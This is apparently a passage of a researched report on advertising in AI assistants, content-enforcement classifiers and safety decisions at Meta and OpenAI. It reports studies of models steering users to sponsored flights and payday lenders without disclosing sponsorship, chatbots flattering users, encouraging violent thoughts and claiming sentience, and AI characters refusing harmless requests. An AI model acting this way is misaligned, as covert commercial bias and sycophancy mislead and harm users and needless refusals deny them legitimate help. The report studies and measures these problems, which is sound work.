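Meta promises not to show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The promise covers only ads, so it leaves open whether a conversation about an illness can affect which posts a person sees. It is also hard to apply when a conversation only hints at one of these topics. Someone who asks for low-sugar recipes may have revealed a health condition without naming it.

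The change covers "most regions", and Meta hopes to extend it to the rest. Users can adjust what they see through Ads Preferences and feed controls, but they can opt out only by not using Meta AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect a person's other Meta accounts unless that person has added WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center, which links accounts across Meta's apps.

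Muse has stricter rules. Meta promises to keep both Muse conversations and the data on each user's virtual machine, the cloud computer where their agent runs, away from its ad systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is only a policy, because nothing technical yet prevents Meta from looking at the data. Meta said in September that a confidential version, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, would arrive later in the year. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, for now, Meta can use queries to its models by default, although users can turn this off.

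Two assistants from the same company therefore follow opposite rules, sometimes inside the same app. Telling Meta AI about a new baby may lead to ads for prams, but telling Muse should not. Many people probably won't know which rule applies to the chat they have open.

### Buying through Muse

Meta has said that Muse contains no ads. On the company's October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted to make money from the agent sooner, through transaction fees and subscriptions (Sunny, *Meta's Muse AI*).

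Once the user approves a purchase, Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a one-time card, so the shop never sees the user's own card number. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an analysis of the code found three ways of checking out, including one for shops on the e-commerce service Shopify. In early October, *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) said purchases at Shopify stores were coming soon.

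A fee gives Meta a reason to help users finish a task quickly, but also a reason to recommend buying over not buying and, if the fee is a percentage, to recommend more expensive products. Meta could also favour some sellers without selling ads. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* that an instruction file for Muse limits it to checking three web stores per request and requires it to fill its top five picks with well-known merchants. Users can buy a product without leaving the chat only if it is in Meta's own catalogue. There are innocent reasons for all this, since well-known shops are less likely to cheat customers and each extra search takes time. But a small shop with a better price may be left out of the comparison, and the user cannot see that it is missing.

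The agent may also have few users for this service at first. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### Ads under ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion in under 200 days. By October, the ads covered 89 countries and had over 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. The $3 billion figure projects a seasonal peak over a whole year, so it probably overstates what OpenAI will earn from ads.

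Even at $3 billion a year, ads would bring in about $2.50 per weekly ChatGPT user. At its first-quarter rate, Meta's ad revenue is about $62 a year per daily user of its apps. Weekly counts include more occasional users than daily counts do, and many ChatGPT users see no ads, but the gap is still large. OpenAI has much less ad revenue to protect than Meta and much more room to increase it.

ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that the system selects ads using the current conversation, the ad and its landing page, and the advertiser's hints about relevant topics. If the user has personalization on, it also uses signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns and runs the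 auction.

OpenAI calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't publish the formula, but in the usual design the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to outscore the runner-up. A $3 bid with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4 and beats a $4 bid with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 2.0. The winner pays 2.0/0.8, or $2.50 a click. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click.

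ChatGPT shows no ads to subscribers on the Plus, Pro and business plans or to users OpenAI identifies as under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also rules out ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics. More important for alignment, it promises that ads do not influence answers, that advertisers never see or buy conversations, and that OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

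Like ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews carry ads. Google introduced them on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

### When the operator prefers the dearer flight

OpenAI's promise about answers matters partly because models do not always ignore commercial pressure from the companies that operate them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but did not require it. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random, so a model's preference for a particular brand could not explain the results.

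Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When a user asked to book a specific flight with another airline, every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative. The models' responses contained no detectable lies about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

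Wu and colleagues also asked whose interests moved the models. They described the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward models' loss and turns the sum into a probability, $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. A large $\beta$ means that the model weighs the cost to the user heavily, and a large $\gamma$ means the same for the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. When Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model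 wasn't trying to maximize the company's profit. It followed the suggestion unless the user seemed unable to afford it.

Most models suggested a harmful product even to users in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit, and then had such a user ask for advice. All the models except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of their answers. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials. The researchers counted these cases by keyword, however, so they would have included answers that mentioned a lender only as a last resort.

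Maier and colleagues found that users can partly reduce sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask for. Across ten open models, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without the table lowered the rate nearly as much, to 2.4%. This works well for people who know they want the lowest price. It would help less with choosing a mattress or insurance policy, where the user needs the assistant's judgement about quality.

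The exact rates are uncertain. In the replication, the sponsored share of the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which language model classified them. The models tested are also no longer the newest. The experiments put the commercial pressure into the instructions, which OpenAI has promised not to do. They show that most models would follow commercial instructions from an operator, so users are protected mainly by the operator's decision not to give such instructions.

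### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect on people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

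| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

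Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

Placing a book first made little difference, but arguing for it nearly tripled the rate compared with search. Labels did not reduce that effect by a statistically significant amount. These results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads outside the answer, since an ad in a box is more like placing a book first than arguing for it. They also mean labels would do little to protect users if an assistant started arguing for sponsors.

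The persuasion did not obviously harm the participants. When offered a dollar for their book, people in the persuasion groups kept it about as often as the others, and the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points once they learned what had happened. But the sponsored books were a random sample of the catalogue, so they were as good as the rest on average. Real sponsors may pay for promotion because a product is overpriced or hard to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which reviews these experiments, also cautions that a model's product choices don't measure how much a person benefits.

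### Which way the money pulls

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that using chats for ads gives Meta another financial reason to keep people talking. She also asked whether the chatbots would start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility of paid bias in answers, including political ones, and cites evidence that models persuade about as well as people do. Meta already reports on its assistant somewhat as it does on its feed. It told investors that sessions per user of Meta AI had grown by double digits after a new model arrived, which measures use but not whether people got what they came for.

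On the other side, someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants it done, and so does a company that pays for every reply. Subscribers can cancel, and a disappointed user can take the same question to a rival in seconds, whereas someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends. OpenAI says it puts trust ahead of revenue and expects people to keep paying for products they value. Wu and colleagues accept that bad recommendations could cost a platform users in the long run.

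These forces work best on faults that users can see. People will leave an assistant that is slow or full of ads, but they are much less likely to leave over biased advice, which most participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiments never noticed. Subscriptions don't solve the problem either, because people also renew out of habit, and a company can raise renewals by making its assistant more flattering. Assistants with ads may therefore fail as feeds did, with ad revenue rewarding longer use at the user's expense. This prediction is stronger for shopping and personal conversations than for ordinary questions, and nobody has yet documented the failure in ChatGPT or Meta AI.

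### Checking the promises

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports early evidence that ads have not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismiss them. This suggests that the ads don't annoy people much, but trust would also stay high if answers became biased and nobody noticed. Standard tests of ability would also fail to reveal this bias. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment with ads embedded in a chatbot's answers, performance on some benchmarks fell by only about 2%.

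A better test of whether ads influence answers would track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, with rival brands as a comparison. Outsiders could run it by asking the same questions every week. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be easier but less reliable, because the two may use different models, and a bias introduced in training could affect both.

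The promise about time spent is harder to check from outside, since a long conversation may be a useful one. The best evidence would be the metrics OpenAI uses to reward models and approve launches, along with a holdout of free users who see no ads. The promise also covers only time spent, so OpenAI could keep it while pursuing more daily visits. Its internal goals in late 2025 included 5% more daily users.

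Researchers could mention an unusual product to Muse from one set of new accounts and to Meta AI from another, then count the ads for it in each feed. If the ads appeared only after the Meta AI conversations, that would support Meta's promise. Testing Muse's shopping advice would require comparing its picks with prices across many shops and counting how often it chooses sellers that pay Meta a fee. Outsiders could compare the prices now, but only Meta knows which sellers pay.

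## Enforcement classifiers

Meta's promise not to base ads on conversations about health depends on software that can recognize those conversations. Enforcement classifiers similarly recognize content that breaks a platform's rules. Every classifier makes mistakes, and a company has to choose whether it would rather miss more of the content it is looking for or wrongly flag more of the rest.

### From a score to an action

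A classifier outputs a score, usually a probability, and the company sets a threshold above which the software acts. One classifier can have several thresholds. A platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, demote those above 0.8 and send those above 0.6 to human reviewers.

A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent items. Since violations are rare, even a small error rate on innocent items adds up to many mistakes. Suppose users send 10 million messages, of which 10,000 break a rule. At a lenient threshold, the classifier catches 90% of violations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 9,000 violations and 99,900 innocent messages, so only about 8% of the messages it flags are violations (its precision). At a strict threshold, with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it catches only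 5,000 violations but wrongly flags just 999 messages, which raises precision to about 83%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages break the rule, and the classifier has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and how common violations are. If ten times as many messages broke the rule, precision at the lenient threshold would be 48%.

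A second classifier can ease the trade-off. The company runs a fast one on everything, then sends whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate one or to a human reviewer. The last column below adds a second stage to the lenient threshold, again with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, assuming the two stages make unrelated errors.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
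| Violations caught | 9,000 | 5,000 | 8,100 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| Innocent messages flagged | 99,900 | 999 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 83% | 89% |

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three successively stronger models to search 1.4 million English prompts for ones that had drawn harmful social behaviour from ChatGPT. Running the strongest model on every prompt would have cost too much, so the first two reduced the number it had to process. Real gains are smaller than those in the table, because a sarcastic post that misleads one model may well mislead the next.

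### The share found and the share removed

In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. That March, a team of Facebook employees estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5% of the views of hate speech. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6% of violating content. These internal figures come from the Fox Business article *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which includes part of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

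Both sets of figures can be right, because the 97% covers only the posts that Facebook removed. If 2,000 posts break the rule and Facebook removes 100, of which software found 97, the published rate is 97% even though 95% of the violating posts are still up.

A company can raise this rate by handling fewer complaints. Suppose software finds 90 posts and complaints lead to the removal of another 10, for a rate of 90%. If reviewers get through only half as many complaints, the rate rises to almost 95% and more hate speech stays up. According to the Journal, Facebook in about 2019 cut the time its reviewers spent on hate speech complaints, which made its software look more successful in the public statistics.

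Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen (2021), responded to the reporting in a public post, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He accepted that the 97% figure doesn't show what the company misses. But he objected to judging its work by removals alone, because Facebook also demotes posts when it is less certain about them. The company sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid silencing people who describe or condemn hatred they have encountered. He preferred to judge the company by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to 0.05% of views.

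This is a good reply to the internal estimates, because a demoted post does less harm if few people see it. At that prevalence, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. But that is an average, and someone targeted for abuse may see it daily.

Prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample of views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in the prevalence of nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram largely to changes in how the company trains its reviewers. Such changes can also cause a fall, so a trend in prevalence means little unless the labelling stays constant.

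### Languages other than English

The trade-off between the two kinds of mistake is worse in languages where a company has fewer labelled examples, because the classifier is less able to tell violations from innocent posts. Facebook's staff had this type of problem with the classifier for civic posts, which missed many of them in countries at high risk of unrest.

A global average can hide such a gap. If 90% of violations are in larger languages, where recall is 60%, and the rest are in smaller languages, where it is 10%, overall recall is 55%. That looks only slightly worse than the figure for the larger languages, although users of the smaller ones have almost no protection.

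A language gap also appeared in the training of Meta's AI characters, which often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi. Nie and colleagues found that the reward model was biased towards English responses. On a set of difficult test prompts, the characters answered in the wrong language 75% of the time. Extra training data, including comparisons chosen to correct the reward model, reduced this to 1.5%, so the company could fix the problem quickly once it had looked for it. These figures measure the language of the replies and not their safety, so a language gap in the characters' safety filters is only a prediction.

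### Meta's change in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to use less automated enforcement. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company would focus its scanning on illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on users' reports for milder violations.

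Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and its actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation was largely unchanged.

SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Lebanon, objected that the drop in mistakes was "a byproduct of reduced proactive enforcement". The arithmetic supports this objection. If one removal in ten is wrong, reducing removals from 7.4 million to 3.4 million reduces mistakes from 740,000 to 340,000, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

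Precision would show whether accuracy had improved, but Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, too late for a comparison with the period before the change. It was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Because this is a share of all posts rather than of removals, it would look small even if most removals were wrong.

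The steady prevalence is better evidence for Meta's decision, because it suggests that many of the posts the company stopped removing had few viewers. But Meta presented the change as part of a plan to allow more speech, and if Meta loosens a rule, the posts it now allows no longer count towards prevalence.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that violent and graphic content did become more common on Facebook because of changes meant to reduce enforcement mistakes. Its prevalence fell from about 0.19% to 0.15% of views at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It rose to about 0.20% by the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events.

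Better classifiers can reduce both false positives and false negatives, whereas changing the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. In one of Meta's tests, large language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software and human reviewers. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% to 0.07% between late 2025 and mid-2026. The company is moving more of its enforcement to such systems, while people continue to write the policies, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

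### How sure Meta had to be about a fraudster

Fraud remained one of Meta's priorities, but the company required unusual certainty before banning an advertiser. Its systems had to be at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz reported on for Reuters in November 2025 (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Consider 1,000 advertisers that the systems rate 90% likely to be committing fraud. If the estimates are accurate, 900 of them are fraudsters, and the 95% threshold leaves all 900 on the platform.

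A threshold implies a judgement about costs. Let $C$ be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and $H$ the harm from leaving a fraudulent one alone. Banning an advertiser who is fraudulent with probability $p$ is worthwhile if $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

A 95% threshold therefore makes sense if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. A high threshold for hate speech protects people's freedom to speak, but for fraud it mainly protects businesses and Meta's revenue, while users bear the losses.

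Meta did, however, charge suspects below the threshold more for their ads. In a hypothetical second-price auction, like the one for ChatGPT's ads, a suspect bids $4 a click and the system counts this as $3. If the best honest bid is $3.20, the suspect loses an auction it would otherwise have won. If the best honest bid is $2.50, the suspect still wins but pays $3.33 a click instead of $2.50. The penalty reduces the number of scam ads and raises what Meta earns from those that remain.

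A lawsuit quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* claims that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had found fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If he is right, the lawsuit's claim is true of the price of a single ad but not of Meta's total revenue.

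The documents also estimate that users saw 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day, and that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that the revenue estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. Meta later announced it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like the 97% for hate speech, this percentage doesn't show how many scam ads Meta missed.

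MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta asked a court in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. No classifier can catch all misleading content, but that doesn't justify a particular threshold.

The wording of a rule also limits enforcement. When Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its policies. A classifier that caught every policy violation would still have missed the other 77%, which included promotions for fake concert tickets.

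Users' reports were not a reliable backup. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta may have improved since then, and these reports concerned scams, but the estimate is a reason for caution about Meta's decision to rely more on user reports for milder violations.

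### Filters and refusals in an assistant

A flagged ad from one of Meta's large Chinese agencies could run for days while it waited for human review, but an assistant's filters can block a response before the user sees it. This advantage over feeds depends on stricter safeguards than Grok had when it posted millions of sexual images.

Meta's system for AI characters is fail-closed, meaning it blocks anything that does not pass its checks. When a user creates a character, the system rejects it if it fails any required safety rule and sends ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

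Repeated checks make false positives more noticeable. If filters on prompts and responses each have a false-positive rate of 1%, an innocent exchange has about a 2% chance of being blocked. Over a conversation of 20 exchanges, the chance of at least one block is 33% if the errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it is only 0.4%. An assistant therefore needs a high threshold for blocking so that ordinary conversations work, but this usually lets more violations through.

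The company can also train the model to follow the rules, which it can't do with the people who post to a feed. Suppose this training cuts the number of violating responses from 10,000 to 1,000 in 10 million. The strict filter from the earlier example then catches 500 and wrongly blocks about 1,000, so its precision falls from 83% to 33%. But only 500 violations reach users instead of 5,000, so comparing the two products by precision alone would favor the more dangerous one.

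A model trained to refuse will also refuse some harmless requests. These false refusals correspond to wrongful removals in a feed, and Nie and colleagues documented them in Meta's AI characters. On prompts from real users, false refusals fell from over 20% of responses in early versions to under 5% in version 15. On prompts from internal testers, they peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and settled at around 20%. These figures count only the model's own refusals, not blocks by the filters, so users may have been obstructed more often.

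Nie and colleagues attribute the peaks to overcautious safety training that later versions corrected. But their main list of response metrics has no measure of how often the model gives an unsafe answer, so fewer false refusals could mean that the model had become better at recognizing harmless requests or more willing to answer everything. Meta's count of enforcement mistakes in its feeds was ambiguous for the same reason.

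Pressure from users mostly favours answering. A user notices a false refusal at once, while someone who gets a harmful answer they asked for may be pleased with it. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a reward model trained on them gave low scores even to justified refusals. An assistant trained or selected using such signals will probably become too permissive unless its launch process also counts unsafe answers.

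### Harm that no single message contains

Some harm builds up over a conversation even though each message would pass a filter. OpenAI says a message can seem harmless by itself but be part of a worrying pattern within or across conversations.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is heading towards serious harm, and that a certain kind of gloomy remark is twice as likely in those conversations as in others. One such remark raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, far below any sensible threshold. If the remarks are independent, ten raise it to 51% and fifteen to 97%. A classifier that scores one message at a time never combines this evidence. In practice, the remarks are rarely independent, which makes the evidence harder to combine. Someone who has had a bad day may make fifteen in an evening without being in any danger.

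*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of about 20,000 per person. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% described the chatbot as sentient. Few filters would block a single compliment, even though thousands of compliments can support a delusion.

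Some of the messages were dangerous even in isolation. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on and that such messages may keep people talking, but they can't use their logs to tell these explanations apart.

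The researchers also had to set thresholds. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each of 28 descriptions. A score of 7 was enough for most descriptions, but the researchers required 9 for those about harm, accepting that they would miss some cases to avoid false positives. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61. Because trained people disagree this often about what a message means, a company can't expect near-perfect precision from software.

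Huang and colleagues tested newer models under controlled conditions. They wrote a code of conduct against encouraging harmful intimacy, dependence or overlong conversations, and checked whether the models followed it when replying to 969 real or lightly rewritten opening messages. They also tested the models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT had followed the code in its first reply but broken it in a later one. Grok 4.7, the best of the models tested, broke it at least once for 32% of the opening messages and in 39% of the conversations.

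More replies mean more chances to break a rule, which explains part of that increase. The models' ranking also changed, which is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 had the fifth and sixth lowest violation rates on opening messages but ranked 11th and 14th out of 16 on conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more in later turns. A company that tested only first replies would have missed this drop.

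The model itself can also improve. Grok 3 violated 67% of the checks on opening messages, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, violated 14%. But Grok 4.7 still failed to say it was an AI in 53% of the cases where the code called for it. Breaking the code suggests risk but doesn't prove harm, and five turns are very few compared with the histories Moore and colleagues read.

OpenAI has responded to the problem with "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about possible risks it might miss from the latest message alone. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover a slow growth in dependence on the chatbot.

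### Measuring prevalence in private chats

Outsiders could estimate how many of Grok's images were sexual because Grok had posted them publicly, but they can't draw a random sample of private chats. Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, so their percentages describe those 19 people, not users in general. Huang and colleagues used messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. The published version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic or identified as coming from minors, which are among those where enforcement matters most. Both studies covered only English, and Moore's team excluded eight logs in other languages.

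Companies can sample their own logs, and Meta could publish prevalence for its assistants as it does for its feeds. Prevalence alone would not show how violations are spread across users. In the example of 10 million messages, the 10,000 violations could be one message to each of 10,000 people or 500 messages to each of 20 people. The prevalence is 0.1% either way, but the second case looks much more like the histories that Moore and colleagues collected. Meta could distinguish the two cases by also publishing the share of users with many violating messages.

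Estimating such a figure requires a large sample. If a harmful pattern affects one user in 10,000, a random sample of 20,000 users will contain about two affected users, and finding them means reading or scanning months of private conversation. The confidential version of Muse that Meta has promised would make this harder, because even Meta's safety staff couldn't read the conversations. Meta could run a classifier inside the encrypted environment and collect only the totals, but outsiders would need a way to check the classifier's precision and recall without seeing the conversations.

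## Integrity teams and who decides

Measuring a harm in posts or private chats reduces it only if someone with authority over the product acts on the result. Integrity teams usually lack that authority. They can recommend a change, but the managers who run the feed or the assistant decide whether to launch it, and those managers are also responsible for how much people use the product.

### How a safety proposal reaches a decision

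A proposal usually starts with evidence of harm, which comes from classifiers, user reports or surveys. The integrity team designs a change, such as a lower ranking weight or a reminder to take a break, and runs an A/B test. In a launch review, managers weigh the reduction in harm against any fall in core metrics such as daily users, sessions and time spent. If a metric falls past its guardrail, the team has to persuade the people responsible for that metric to accept the loss, or come back with a weaker version.

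The two sides of this comparison rarely have equally good evidence. Software logs how much everyone in the test uses the app, but the company learns how people feel only from those who answer a survey. With 5,000 survey answers in each group, a test will often miss an improvement smaller than about 0.06 standard deviations. With 5 million logged users in each group, it can detect a change in use about thirty times smaller. Managers therefore get a precise estimate of any drop in use but only a rough estimate of any improvement in how people feel.

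Guardrails on time spent are a particular problem for features that are supposed to reduce it. If a share $u$ of users has such a feature switched on, and it cuts their time by a fraction $e$, total time falls by $ue$. A guardrail that tolerates a fall of at most $g$ then requires

$$u \le \frac{g}{e}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reminder cuts the time its users spend on the platform by 10%, and the guardrail allows total time to fall by 0.5%. At most 5% of users can then have the reminder on. An opt-in version that 0.2% of users turn on passes the review because so few people use it that total time falls by only 0.02%. A default version that half of users keep on lowers total time by 5%, ten times the limit.

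### Instagram's break reminder

In August 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard sworn testimony about a proposal of this kind. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had taken Meta to trial, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. One witness, George Volichenko, was a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023. He measured how many teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that suggests a 10-minute pause once a session passes a set length. At the time, users had to switch it on themselves.

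About two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's features for limiting excessive use, according to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026), which draws on courtroom reports by MLex and Bloomberg. Volichenko called this almost negligible. Instagram considered turning the reminder on by default but decided against it because it expected the change to hurt core metrics. Volichenko testified that staff feared large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to report and explain to their superiors.

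That fear helps explain how a safety proposal can fail even if none of the people deciding on it opposes protecting teenagers. Managers who approve the proposal have to account for a visible fall in the numbers, but they can reject it without having to explain anything.

Documents shown at the trial put the reminder's use higher, at 1.8% of teens, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*. The two figures probably count different things, such as switching the reminder on and taking the break. When Instagram launched the feature in December 2021, its head, Adam Mosseri, announced that more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on. That share can be high even if very few teens use the feature. If 18 teens in 1,000 set a reminder and 90% of them keep it, about 16 in 1,000 have one.

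Mosseri testified that the feature had helped less than hoped. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he also defended Instagram's safety record and objected to the emphasis on low usage. That objection is fair, because low usage alone doesn't show bad faith. Teenagers may not want to be told to stop, and many would dismiss a default reminder without reading it. The more damaging part of Volichenko's testimony is the reason he gave for the refusal, though this is one former employee's account and the jury never ruled on it.

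Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their mental well-being. He said of Meta that if users step away, "they are not going to make any money" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

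Béjar had earlier shown how much the first step, measuring harm, can affect the later ones. While he was a consultant at Instagram, his team surveyed users about bad experiences, and about one in eight of those under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. A measure of prevalence based on the company's rules would miss many of these, because a message can be unwelcome without breaking a rule. Meta answered in 2023 that surveys and prevalence measure different things and that it acts on both. But a team whose official metric is prevalence will find it hard to justify a costly change with a survey.

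### Facebook's civic integrity team

These conflicts predate the break reminder. In late 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook staff had trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world". Strongly demoting those posts improved the feed but reduced sessions, the number of times people opened the app. The staff then tested a weaker demotion, which Facebook approved. It left more of the objectionable posts in place but did not reduce sessions.

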